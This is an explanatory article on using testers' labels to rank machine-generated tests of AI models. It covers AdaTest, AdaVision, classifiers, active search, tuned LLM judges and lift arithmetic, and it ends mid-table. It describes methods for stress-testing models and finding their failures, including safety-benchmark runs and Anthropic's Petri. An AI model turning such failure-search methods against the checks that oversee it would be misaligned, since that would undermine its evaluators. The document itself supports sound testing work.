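# Using testers' labels to prioritise candidate tests of AI models

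## Why do testers need help choosing which tests to judge?

Developers test an AI model before they release it and again after they change it. They give it inputs and decide whether each output is acceptable. Software can now write thousands of test inputs, but a person often still has to judge the outputs, so testers have far more tests than they have time for. Triage helps them use that time better. A small statistical model, the triage classifier, learns from the judgements testers have already made and predicts the outcomes of tests that nobody has read. Testers then read the likely failures first and skip the likely passes. The AI model being tested, called the target model below, is separate from the classifier and usually much larger.

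### A test, an expectation and a label

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) defines a test as an input together with an expectation about the model's behaviour. For example, companies use sentiment classifiers to label text such as product reviews and customer feedback as positive, neutral or negative. A test of such a classifier might pair the input "I am a racial minority" with the expectation that the output will not be "negative", because the speaker is stating a fact without complaining. When Ribeiro and Lundberg tried this sentence on a commercial classifier from Microsoft, the output was "negative".

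The input, output and expectation form a test, which is a candidate until a person judges it. That judgement, called the user label, can be pass, fail or off-topic. The label here is "fail". A test is "off-topic" if it falls outside the subject the tester is examining or is unrealistic for the model's intended use.

A program can check some expectations, such as whether the output matches a one-word answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends that developers use such automatic checks wherever they suffice. Its documentation describes human grading as the most flexible and highest-quality method, but slow and expensive. The difficulty of judging outputs is older than language models. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the "test oracle problem" of telling a system's correct behaviour on a given input from behaviour that may be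 incorrect. If nobody has automated that decision, a person has to make it.

A person judging a generated test has to decide whether the expectation is right as well as whether the model met it. Suppose the test sentence is "I am tired of being silenced", again with the expectation that the output will not be "negative". If a sentiment classifier returns "negative", a program that compares the output with the expectation will record a failure. But the sentence is negative, so the model was right and the test was wrong. A reader can see this at once, but the program cannot detect it.

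### How automatic generation moved the bottleneck

Until about 2022, testers were short of ideas for tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool that gave testers a grid of linguistic abilities to cover and a way to turn templates into many test cases. Practitioners who used it created twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs, but they still had to imagine what might go wrong. In its account of the work that followed, Microsoft describes such methods as so laborious that testers cover only a small part of the possible inputs. Fully automatic methods cover more, but they can check only narrow properties, such as whether a model gives the same answer to two wordings of one question.

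In AdaTest, a tool by Ribeiro and Lundberg, a language model writes tests and the user judges them. The user starts with a few tests on one topic. The program copies some of them, seven by default, into a prompt for OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It favours tests that the target model failed or nearly failed, but adds some randomness and penalises similarity to keep the prompt varied. GPT-3 continues the list, typically 25 to 150 times per prompt, and each continuation is a proposed test. The program runs the proposals through the target model and sorts them by a failure score. The user reads the top few and accepts the valid ones, which feed into the next prompt.

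The failure score comes from the target model's output. In the example about minorities, it is the probability that the sentiment classifier assigns to "negative", and a higher probability means a stronger violation of the expectation. Repeating the loop raises the score. One user began with "This is not good", which the classifier gave a probability of 0 for "positive". "I didn't think the pizza was any good" scored 0.28, and the user eventually reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier labelled positive with a probability of 0.94.

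In one of two user studies by Ribeiro and Lundberg, ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older language model used here to complete users' sentences. Each participant did eight tasks of eight minutes, some with AdaTest and some with CheckList. Every task started from four tests that the model passed. Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, excluding invalid tests and near-duplicates.

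The other study recruited 24 people with no background in programming or data science. They looked for acceptable political statements that Perspective API, a model for moderating online comments, would mark as toxic. On each topic they spent five minutes with an improved version of Dynabench, a platform where people write inputs by hand to make a model fail, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found these statements at about ten times the rate with AdaTest. Because AdaTest always came second, practice may explain part of the difference. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper limit of 2.5 times on the effect of practice, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

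These are large gains in speed, but failures per minute do not measure what share of the existing failures a tester found, or how many lay further down the sorted list. Neither study gave testers the same proposals in random order, so the gain from sorting cannot be separated from the gain from having GPT-3 write the tests. For the non-experts, Ribeiro and Lundberg credit most of the gain to the language model's search and to building on failures already found.

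Tests have since become easier to generate, and longer. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds whole conversations with the target model and another scores the transcripts, so that researchers can read the most concerning ones. Anthropic built it because there are far more behaviours worth checking than researchers can test by hand, and has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ordinary software built on language models presents a similar problem. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) lists the manual effort of analysing outputs as one reason why nobody can test such applications exhaustively.

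### Where the failure score breaks down

AdaTest's score measures how far the target model's output departs from the expectation, but not which of the two is wrong. The test "I am tired of being silenced" therefore ranks near the top of the list, because the sentiment classifier is confident and correct while the expectation is wrong. This problem should get worse as target models improve, because real failures become rarer while the language model that writes the tests may keep producing wrong expectations at much the same rate. Tests with wrong expectations would then make up more of the few that the user reads.

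Free text causes a different difficulty. A sentiment classifier gives a probability for each of three classes, which can be used as a score, but a model that writes a paragraph gives no probability that the paragraph is acceptable. For text generation, AdaTest therefore needs another classifier to check the output, such as one that detects toxic language in whatever the target model writes after "Immigrants are". This works if a classifier already exists for the property being tested, but there is no ready-made one for the rule that a particular shop's support agent should refund small sums and escalate likely fraud.

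The usual approach in 2026 is to have a second language model judge the output against written requirements. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes an open-source tool that generates tests from such requirements and scores them this way. Its model judges typically agreed with human annotators on 80 to 90% of cases, while human annotators agreed with one another on about 90%. At those rates, a judge would disagree with human annotators on 100 to 200 tests in a batch of 1,000, which can equal or exceed the number of real failures. Judge models also differ in strictness, and Microsoft advises against treating the results as a substitute for human review.

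A tester's labels show what that tester counts as a failure on a particular topic, information that neither the failure score nor the written requirement contains. If the tester has marked several complaints like "I am tired of being silenced" as correctly handled, a classifier trained on those labels can move similar sentences down the list. It can do the same for free text, since it needs only examples of outputs that the tester accepted and rejected. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, an image-model testing tool that re-ranks its tests with small classifiers of this type.

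### Finding failures, training a model and estimating a rate

The best test to label next depends on what the label is for. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) separates three easily confused purposes: finding as many members of a class as possible, training an accurate model, and estimating how large the class is. Suppose a triage classifier gives three unread tests a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of failing, and the tester has time to label only one.

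A tester who wants to find failures should read the test with a 90% chance of failing. Garnett and colleagues call this problem active search and measure success by the number of failures among the labelled tests. When the tester can label only one more test, the best choice is always the one most likely to fail.

A tester who wants to improve the classifier might prefer the test at 50%, because the classifier is least able to predict its label. Choosing which items to label so that the model becomes accurate is ordinary active learning, and picking the most uncertain item is one of its simplest rules. Garnett and colleagues point out that a search may be very successful at discovery and still produce a model that is wrong about large parts of the pool.

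Estimating the failure rate calls for selecting tests at random. In active testing, introduced by Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) in *Active Testing*, each test's chance of selection is proportional to the loss the tester expects from it. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the three tests' chances are in the ratio 9 to 5 to 1. The estimate then weights each result to correct for its chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues warn that without this correction, labelling the cases a model is least certain about will probably overestimate its loss, because those cases tend to be harder than average. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to these models and typically cut the estimation error by 25 to 50% compared with giving every test an equal chance.

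A small number of responses per prompt can be enough to estimate how often a model fails but too few to find many of the prompts that cause failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, first with five responses to each prompt and then with 150. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554, so five responses missed about half of them. The larger count is probably somewhat inflated, because an automated judge labelled the responses and one wrong label among 150 is enough to add a prompt to the count.

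A single tool can both estimate a model's average score and find its failures if it changes how it selects inputs. *ProEval*, developed at Google DeepMind (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), uses one statistical model of the target's performance for both purposes. To estimate the average score, it selects the input that most reduces the variance of the estimate. To find failures, it selects inputs whose predicted severity, plus an allowance for uncertainty, exceeds a threshold.

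That allowance matters because choosing the test most likely to fail is guaranteed to be best only for the last label. Garnett and colleagues give an example with three items, two of which are known to share the same label. Suppose the items are tests, the linked pair has a 30% chance of both failing, the unrelated test has a 40% chance of failing, and the tester can judge only two of the three. Starting with the unrelated test finds 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 failures on average. Starting with one of the linked pair finds 0.88, because if it fails, the other will too, and if it passes, the tester can judge the unrelated test next. Failures of AI models often come in related groups like this.

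### A pool of 1,000 tests

Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate tests of a sentiment classifier, produced in ten rounds of 100 proposals each. If somebody labelled them all, they would find 100 failures and 900 passes. The pool's failure rate, the share of its tests that fail, is 10%.

The failures are of two kinds, each with a cause or theme that a person can recognise. Kind A has 80 failures, all neutral statements about someone's identity that the target model labels negative. Kind B has 20, all compliments unrelated to identity and built on a negation, such as "I don't think that I've ever seen a nicer town", which the target model also labels negative. The tester has so far come across only kind A, so the triage classifier's training labels include no failures of kind B. The classifier flags 200 tests as likely failures and predicts that the other 800 will pass. The tester reads the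 200 and skips the 800, which are the set-aside tests.

| | Flagged | Set aside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of kind A | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Failures of kind B | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged tests that fail, which here is 80 out of 200, or 40%. Most of the 120 false alarms are statements about identity that the target model handled correctly but that look like the ones it got wrong. Recall is the share of all failures in the pool that the tester finds. A tester who reads every flagged test finds 80 of the 100 failures, so recall is 80%.

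The missed-failure rate is the share of set-aside tests that are failures. Here it is 20 out of 800, or 2.5%, and all 20 failures belong to kind B. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of all failures that the tester missed, which is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The missed-failure rate is much lower because most of the set-aside tests are passes.

The tester reads the 200 flagged tests and labels 80 of them "fail", so the precision is 40%. Recall and the missed-failure rate are still unknown because they depend on the 800 tests that nobody has read.

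## How does a classifier learn from a few labels which tests will fail?

The triage classifier that flagged 200 of the 1,000 tests can be a very simple model. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts or images, already place similar items close together, so the classifier only has to learn where the tester's failures lie among them. The published algorithm for AdaVision, an image-testing tool by Gao and colleagues, shows every step of this process, from the first search to the sorted list.

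### One round of AdaVision

Suppose a tester wants to know where an image classifier goes wrong on bananas. The classifier, called the target model, names one object in each photo, and a test passes if that object is there. The tester types a topic, such as "a photo of a banana". AdaVision embeds the topic with CLIP, a model that represents texts and images in the same space, so that a description lies close to the images it fits. It then fetches the nearest images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, and runs the target model on them.

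The tester then labels a few of the results, prioritising failures. If the model calls a banana on a kitchen counter a "microwave" and there is no microwave in the photo, the test fails. Participants in a study by Gao and colleagues found that a leading image classifier associated kitchen counters with microwaves. A photo with no banana is off-topic.

These labels shape the next search. AdaVision draws up to three of the earlier on-topic tests at random, and a test's chance of being drawn is proportional to the weight

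1 − y·s

where y is −1 for a failure and 1 for a pass, and s is the target model's confidence in its output, from 0 to 1. A failure at 90% confidence has a weight of 1.9 and a failure at 40% confidence has 1.4. A pass at 50% has 0.5, and a pass at 90% has only 0.1. If these were the only four labelled tests, a single draw would pick the confident failure about half the time and the confident pass less than 3% of the time. Some commercial models report no confidence. AdaVision then sets s to 1 for every test, which gives all passes a weight of zero and leaves only failures to draw from.

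AdaVision mixes the embeddings of the drawn images in random proportions. It then picks a random point on the arc between this mixture and the embedding of the topic name, and searches for images near that point. A point close to the topic name gives results much like the first search's, while a point close to the mixture gives images that resemble known failures. The point changes every round, so AdaVision searches a different part of the collection each time.

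Some of the new images will be almost the same as old ones, so AdaVision drops any image whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a test the tester has already labelled as a pass or a failure. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The target model then processes the remaining images, and AdaVision trains two small classifiers on all the labels so far. One predicts whether a test will pass or fail, and AdaVision uses it to sort the new tests from the clearest predicted failure to the clearest predicted pass. The other predicts which tests are off-topic, and AdaVision moves those to the end of the list. Training and running the classifiers takes less than a second, so AdaVision retrains them after every round of labels.

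Each topic appears as a folder and each test as a row showing the image, the model's output and the predicted label, which the tester can confirm or correct. Testers can skip predicted passes once the classifiers "seem accurate enough". Gao and colleagues set no threshold, so the tester decides when to do this. For testers who have run out of ideas, GPT-3 generates new topics from prompts such as "List some unexpected places to see a banana". The prompts include the topics that have failed most often so far as examples. The code, published as *AdaVision*, is an adapted copy of AdaTest.

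### How a support vector classifier draws its boundary

Both of AdaVision's small classifiers are support vector classifiers. A support vector classifier treats each labelled test as a point in space and finds a boundary with the failures on one side and the passes on the other. Many boundaries can usually separate the two groups, so the classifier uses the one with the widest margin, which is the empty strip around the boundary. The labelled points on the edges of the margin are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary's position.

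This example uses the sentiment classifier from the pool of 1,000 tests and represents each test with two numbers, u and v. A real embedding contains hundreds of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person. Here, u is higher the more plainly the input sentence states someone's identity, and v is 1 if the output is "neutral" and 3 if it is "negative". The tester has labelled six tests and has not yet read three others.

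| Test | Input | Output | u | v | User label | Score (u + v − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain statement of identity | negative | 5 | 3 | fail | 3 |
| 2 | Longer statement of identity | negative | 4 | 3 | fail | 2 |
| 3 | Passing mention of identity | negative | 3 | 3 | fail | 1 |
| 4 | Passing mention of identity | neutral | 3 | 1 | pass | −1 |
| 5 | Complaint about a neighbour | negative | 1 | 3 | pass | −1 |
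| 6 | Remark about a neighbour | neutral | 1 | 1 | pass | −3 |
| 7 | Statement of identity | negative | 3.5 | 3 | none yet | 1.5 |
| 8 | Complaint that mentions identity | negative | 2.5 | 3 | none yet | 0.5 |
| 9 | Compliment to a town, built on a negation | negative | 0 | 3 | none yet | −2 |

The widest strip between the three failures and the three passes is centred on the line u + v = 5. A test's score is u + v − 5, which is positive on the failure side of the line and negative on the pass side. Tests 3, 4 and 5 are the support vectors, with scores of 1, −1 and −1. Dividing a score by √2 gives the distance from the line, so the strip is 2/√2, or about 1.4, wide. Moving tests 1, 2 or 6 further from the line would not change the line or the strip.

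The arithmetic is the same for longer embeddings. The classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Training scales the weights so that the labelled tests nearest the boundary score 1 and −1. This makes the strip 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the widest strip comes from the smallest ‖w‖ that still keeps every labelled test on its own side of the strip. In practice, the two groups often can't be separated this neatly, so the usual version allows some tests inside the strip or on the wrong side of it, with a penalty for each. Another version can draw curved boundaries by using a function called a kernel.

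For the unread tests, the signed distances are 1.06 for test 7, 0.35 for test 8 and −1.41 for test 9. The classifier predicts that tests 7 and 8 will fail and that test 9 will pass, and the tester sees them in that order. (AdaVision codes failures as −1, so its signs are reversed, but the order is the same.)

The prediction for test 9 is wrong. The test is one of the pool's 20 failures of kind B, which are compliments that the target model labels negative. It scores low because it is far from every failure the tester has labelled, and none of the tests labelled so far is a compliment. Predictions for tests unlike the labelled ones can therefore be unreliable even when those tests are far from the boundary.

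Separating all six labelled tests is no evidence that the classifier is accurate either. When each embedding contains more numbers than there are labelled tests, a flat boundary can almost always separate the tests perfectly, even if the labels are random. Only labelled tests that weren't used in training can show whether the classifier has learned anything.

### Why the output matters and each topic has its own classifier

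AdaVision gives its classifiers the embedding of the image and the embedding of the target model's output, joined end to end. The output is included because a classifier trained on inputs alone would have to make the same prediction for tests 3 and 4 in the table, which both have an input number of 3 and differ only in their output, wrong in one and right in the other. Such a classifier would also keep flagging an input after developers had fixed the model, because the input would be the same.

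A classifier can work from inputs alone when no output exists yet. Broadwater and Broadwater, for example, ranked prompts by their text to decide which should get many more responses. A tester can use this ranking to choose which prompts to run, but not to identify which of two responses to the same prompt is bad.

Joining the embeddings end to end also limits what a classifier with a flat boundary can learn, which is a good reason to train a new one for each topic, as AdaVision does. With a flat boundary, a test's score is the sum of a contribution from the image, a contribution from the output and a constant. Suppose a tester mixes photos of bananas with photos of brooms. Calling a banana "banana" and a broom "broom" gives two passes, and swapping the names gives two failures. The two passes together contain the same photos and outputs as the two failures, so both pairs have the same total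 score. The classifier therefore cannot score both passes below zero and both failures above it.

If every photo shows a banana, the problem goes away. The output "banana" is then right and "broom" is nearly always wrong, so the classifier can learn much of what it needs from the output. A curved boundary could handle both topics at once, but it would need enough labels from each. "Off-topic" also means something different in every topic. With separate classifiers, however, the tester's labels do not carry over, so each new topic starts with none.

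### Searching and sorting

In AdaVision, a label affects what the next search fetches, through the weight 1 − y·s, and the order in which the tester sees the results, through the support vector classifier.

A label can strongly affect either the search or the classifier while hardly affecting the other. A confident pass has almost no influence on the search, but it is as useful to the classifier as a failure at the same distance from the boundary. A support vector classifier needs at least one example of each class to draw a boundary, so a tester who labels only failures will steer the search well but get no help with sorting. Off-topic labels don't affect the search query and only train the classifier that moves similar tests to the end of the list.

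Sorting cannot bring up a test that the search never fetched. The pool of 1,000 tests is now fixed, so further labels can change only their order. But the pool was built over ten rounds of proposals, and if the tester labelled failures of kind A in the early rounds, the later rounds would have brought in more tests like them. The 80 failures of kind A and 20 of kind B may therefore reflect what the tester happened to label first as well as how the target model behaves.

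It is unknown how much of AdaVision's benefit comes from sorting, because the comparison version in Gao and colleagues' user study had neither the adaptive search nor the predicted labels.

### Likely failures first or uncertain tests first?

AdaVision ranks the tests most likely to fail first. The main alternative, uncertainty sampling, starts with the most uncertain tests, those closest to the classifier's decision boundary. *Evidential uncertainty sampling for active learning* (2023) credits this strategy to Lewis and Gale (1994) and describes it as one of the best-known ways to choose what to label.

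In the worked example, a tester who reads likely failures first starts with test 7. If it fails as predicted, the tester has found a failure, but the boundary doesn't move, because test 7 lies between failures the tester had already labelled. A tester who reads uncertain tests first starts with test 8. Suppose the complaint in test 8 really is negative, so the target model was right and the label is "pass". The tester hasn't found a failure, but the new label moves the boundary among tests with the output "negative" from u = 2 to u = 2.75, and the classifier no longer flags the complaints in between. Test 9 comes last under either rule.

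Lawyers who must find the relevant documents in very large collections have argued about the same choice for years. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, simulated such searches on 804,414 news articles and 274,124 emails. Each search started from one relevant document and continued in batches of 200 until it had found 80% of the relevant documents. When every document cost the same to read and the search was a single continuous process, prioritising the documents most likely to be relevant cost 42 to 61% less than prioritising those the classifier was most uncertain about. Prioritising uncertain documents produced a better classifier, but the search ended before the improvement could make up for the extra reading.

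The result can change when labelling has two phases. For example, senior lawyers might label documents to train a classifier, and cheaper reviewers might then read the documents it ranks highest. Yang and colleagues tested a two-phase process in which training labels cost ten times as much as later ones. On the full set of news articles, uncertain-first labelling reduced the total cost by 46% for topics that were common and moderately hard to recognise. For topics that were rare and easy to recognise, it cost about two and a half times as much as likely-first labelling. Averaged over all topics, likely-first labelling was about 6% cheaper.

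Uncertain-first labelling does well on common topics because the top of a likely-first list fills up with near-repeats. *TAR on Social Media* (2021), which applied these methods to content moderation, found that likely-first selection chose too many redundant examples to train a good classifier. For very rare categories the two rules behaved alike, since even the top-ranked items were uncertain. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, where the rules differed much less on rare topics that were hard to recognise than on easy ones.

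A tester who works through a single list is in much the same position as a lawyer in a single continuous search. Every label takes about the same effort and counts towards the result, so the tester should read likely failures first. Uncertain-first labelling makes sense if the classifier will later sort far more tests than anyone will read, such as every new batch for the next year. In a pool with 100 failures, the tester has little chance to make up the time spent on uncertain tests. In 50 of 54 comparisons by Yang and colleagues, uncertain-first labelling did better relative to likely-first when the collection was five times as large. These were simulations with news articles and emails, so the figures may not carry over to tests of AI models, but the reasoning about effort should.

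Likely-first reading is not always best, as the linked-tests example showed. Garnett and colleagues proved that it can do arbitrarily worse than a rule that looks slightly further ahead. But the time needed to compute the best order grows exponentially with the number of unlabelled items, so practical tools use simple rules.

One such tool is ASReview LAB, a free program for researchers screening thousands of articles for a literature review. According to ASReview's *AI Models*, all its current ready-made models combine a support vector classifier with likely-first ordering, as AdaVision does. Users can also choose a mixture in which 5% of the items are random or uncertain. The default model works from counts of words and word pairs, without needing embeddings. Utrecht University's *ASReview LAB* dates the program's current generation to May 2025, so AdaVision's simple classifier is not obsolete.

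### Boosted trees and similarity to known failures

A flat boundary works badly when failures form several separate clusters, but gradient-boosted trees can handle this. A decision tree sorts items by asking yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether one number in the embedding is above 0.2. Each question can depend on the previous answer, so the tree can learn that a feature matters only in combination with another. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs.

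Broadwater and Broadwater used XGBoost, a program for building such trees. They described each prompt by a 1,024-number embedding from an OpenAI model and 35 simple measurements of the text, such as its punctuation, readability and use of negation. They trained the trees on the run of five responses per prompt, then ranked the prompts that had not failed in that run. They used the run of 150 responses per prompt to see which of the ranked prompts could fail.

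They compared several ranking methods by their lift, which is the failure rate among the top-ranked items divided by the failure rate in the whole pool. A lift of 1 means the ranking does no better than chance. The table gives the lift in the top 10% for Qwen 2.5 7B and for a second small open model, Gemma 3n E4B.

| Ranking method | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on embeddings and text measurements | 2.54 | 1.87 |
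| Average similarity to the five most similar known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of known failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings and text measurements | 1.63 | 1.54 |

Logistic regression, which also draws a flat boundary, did worst of the four methods. One likely reason is that the benchmark covers 314 categories of harmful request, so its failures do not all lie in one direction. A classifier for a single topic has an easier task. The other three methods scored too closely to rank, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that their confidence intervals are not a test of whether one method beats another.

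The trees also learned from more than 28,000 responses labelled by an automated judge, far more than a tester could label. Someone using AdaVision may have labelled 20 tests. The more useful result for a tester is that plain similarity did well, because ranking unread tests by their similarity to known failures needs no training and no passing tests. It can start as soon as the tester has found one failure. Boosted trees become an option once the tester has hundreds or thousands of labels.

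### Language models prompted with the tester's labels

A language model can replace the small classifier without further training. The program gives the model a prompt containing some of the tester's labelled tests and one unread test, and the model predicts the unread test's label. The model's original training covered the subject broadly, so the labels only have to correct its predictions where the tester's standard differs from the usual one.

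Databricks illustrates *MemAlign*, a tool for fitting such judge models to human feedback, with a customer's complaint about being charged twice. A support bot correctly explained that one charge would be reversed within 5 to 7 business days. An ordinary judge model approved the reply because it answered the question and gave a timeline. A customer support expert rejected it as too cold because it didn't begin with reassurance.

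Labels matter less when everyone shares the same standard. Whether a logical formula matches an English sentence, for example, depends mostly on the rules of logic. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for errors in two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. The models received no reviewer's labels and answered "yes", "no" or "?" to whether each translation was correct. In one dataset, Google's Gemma 4 marked only about 3% of the correct translations as wrong, so reviewers could begin with the translations it rejected. Labels matter more for judging whether a reply is too cold, because that depends on the company sending it.

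The simplest way to use labels is to paste them into the prompt. LangSmith, LangChain's testing platform, does this with corrections. According to LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples*, a person who disagrees with the judge changes its score and writes a reason, and LangSmith adds the case to later prompts. It includes five examples by default and chooses them at random if there are more. If a tester had made 200 corrections, each prompt would leave out 195 of them, perhaps including the one most like the test being scored.

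Other tools choose the examples more carefully. Potato, a free program for labelling data, can fill the prompt with cases in which the human label contradicted the judge's, on the grounds that these are the most informative. According to Potato's *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, when the program measures whether the new prompt makes the judge agree better with people, it removes a person's correction of a test from the prompt before the judge assesses that test. Otherwise the prompt would contain the answer, and the measured agreement would be too high.

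MemAlign stores cases that the judge found difficult and, for each new test, compares embeddings to choose the most similar ones as examples. The default number is again five, according to *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, the manual for MLflow, the open-source software that includes MemAlign. MemAlign also turns the experts' comments into general rules, such as judging a request's safety by its intent as well as its language, and adds all the rules to every prompt. Testers can read these rules, whereas a support vector classifier gives them only a list of weights. They can also remove the effects of outdated labels from MemAlign.

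Some methods use the labels to change the judge's instructions instead of adding examples:

- Transluce, a research organisation, built an assistant that took the cases where a user disagreed with the judge and proposed a rewritten set of criteria. Transluce no longer recommends this as a main way of working and keeps it for existing users.
- MLflow's *Judge Alignment* offers two programs, SIMBA and GEPA, that revise the wording of a prompt automatically to improve its agreement with human labels.
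- *Codifying the Judge* (2026) gives a language model labelled examples and has it write ordinary computer programs that do the judging. The labels in this case record which of two responses is better.
- *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) fits a judge to human labels by adjusting a soft prompt, a series of learned numbers that does the work of written instructions.

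Databricks reports that in its own experiments, 2 to 10 labelled examples visibly improved a prompted model, most clearly on narrow criteria such as the use of humour. In a smaller experiment on one criterion, written comments worked slightly better than labels alone up to about five examples, after which the gap narrowed. Adding reasons may therefore help when a tester has time to label only a few examples.

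The mix of labels also matters. Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* recommends that at least 30% of the examples be negative. Only 10% of the 1,000 tests in the pool fail, so a tester who labelled tests at random would fall well short of that. Of the 200 tests that the triage classifier flagged, 40% fail. A small classifier can therefore help the tester collect enough failures for a language model's prompt, although they will all be of a kind the tester has already seen.

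Language models are much slower than small classifiers. MemAlign takes seconds to learn from fewer than 50 examples, but looking up the relevant ones adds 0.8 to 1 second per test. For 1,000 tests run one after another, that adds 13 to 17 minutes to the time the judge itself takes. Running many tests in parallel would shorten the wait, but AdaVision's classifiers finish in under a second and can re-sort the list every time the tester pauses.

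Triage also requires ranking the tests, and a judge that answers only "pass" or "fail" leaves them in two unsorted piles. Brunello and colleagues allowed the answer "?", which creates a third pile between those two. A program can also ask the judge how confident it is and sort the tests by that confidence. Potato records the judge's confidence and checks it against human labels, because a judge that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often. To get both speed and a judge that can follow written reasons, a tester can have the small classifier re-sort the whole pool after each round, then send only the tests near the classifier's boundary to the language model.

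## How much labelling does triage save?

The easiest way to measure the saving is to compare how many tests a person labels for each failure found, which is one divided by the precision. In the pool of 1,000 tests, 10% fail, so a tester who reads them in random order must label an average of 10 tests per failure. The triage classifier flags 200 tests, of which 40% fail, so a tester who reads only the flagged tests must label an average of 2.5 per failure.

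Training the classifier also takes labels. If the tester had labelled 50 other tests to train it, the total would be 250 labels for 80 failures, or about 3.1 per failure, ignoring any failures among the 50. These extra labels matter less as the classifier sorts more tests.

### Lift, recall and the failure rate

The flagged tests fail four times as often as the pool as a whole, so their lift is 4. Two equations connect lift to the other measures:

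labels per failure = 1 ÷ (lift × failure rate of the pool)

recall = lift × share of the pool that the tester reads

In the worked example, the tester reads 20% of the pool at a lift of 4 and so finds 80% of the failures. Lift and recall at a given depth therefore express the same finding, as Broadwater and Broadwater point out about their own results.

The same lift saves more labels when failures are rarer. The table shows the effect of a lift of 2.

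| Failure rate of the pool | Labels per failure, random order | Labels per failure, lift of 2 | Labels saved per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

If half the tests fail, the lift cannot exceed 2, because at that point every top-ranked test fails. If 1% fail, the lift could in principle reach 100. However, rare failures give a classifier fewer examples to learn from, so a high lift may be harder to achieve.

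In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) measured the saving using records from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Three human experts labelled 300 conversations without knowing how they had been picked. The researchers picked 100 at random, 100 that had at least ten messages from the customer, and 100 using fixed rules that detected signs such as a customer rephrasing a request or an agent repeating the same action. The experts marked a conversation as informative if it gave a developer a concrete idea for improving the agent. Some successful conversations also met this standard.

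The experts found 82% of the rule-selected conversations informative, compared with 74% of the long ones and 54% of the random ones. They therefore labelled an average of 1.22, 1.35 and 1.85 conversations, respectively, for each informative one. The difference between the rule-selected and long conversations was not statistically significant.

The saving depended heavily on the domain. In the shop conversations, 78% of those selected by the rules were informative, compared with 35% of those selected at random, so finding one informative conversation took about 1.3 labels instead of 2.9. In the airline conversations, all three methods scored between 86% and 96%, so the choice of method made little difference. The rules did not learn from anyone's labels, so these figures don't measure what a trained classifier would add. The experts agreed only moderately on which conversations were informative.

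### AdaVision's experiments

Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision on image models that were among the strongest of their time. One experiment compared its adaptive search with a plain search on the topic name. For each of 12 broad topics, such as "a photo of a banana" or "a photo of a cyclist on the road", one of the researchers labelled the top 100 images from each method. The plain search found few failures. AdaVision also started slowly, but once it had found a few failures, it quickly found more. It therefore found more failures with the same number of labels. Because the researcher labelled every image, however, the experiment does not measure how much labelling a tester saves by skipping images that the model is predicted to pass.

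In a user study, 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field looked for failures in AI models. Sixteen tested an image classifier, 16 an object detector and eight a model that writes captions. Each person did one round with AdaVision and one with a simplified version, in random order and on different subjects. Each round lasted 15 to 20 minutes.

Participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. The standardised effect size, which expresses the gain relative to the spread in the results, was 0.59 for classification, 0.88 for detection and 0.97 for captioning. Researchers usually call 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

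Participants also looked for bugs, meaning topics in which they could collect at least eight or ten failures, depending on the task. With AdaVision, 28 of the 40 found at least one bug, compared with 16 using the simplified version. Twelve found two or more with AdaVision, and one did with the simplified version.

The simplified version lacked the adaptive search, the predicted labels and the suggestions for new topics, so any of the three could have produced the gain. Of the 34 people who used the topic suggestions, 24 said they were helpful. The study also counted failures found in a fixed time, so it measured failures per minute, not labels per failure.

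A further experiment compared AdaVision with Domino, an automatic method that groups a model's errors on an existing test set and writes a caption for each group. If a caption describes a real weakness, the model should also fail often on new images that fit it. Gao and colleagues searched for new images matching each AdaVision topic or Domino caption and labelled the first 50 that fitted. The table gives the average failure rates for two image classifiers, ViT-H/14 and the older ResNet-50. Domino appears twice because the researchers tried two ways of writing its captions.

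| Source of the topics | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic topic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.33% | 15.7% |
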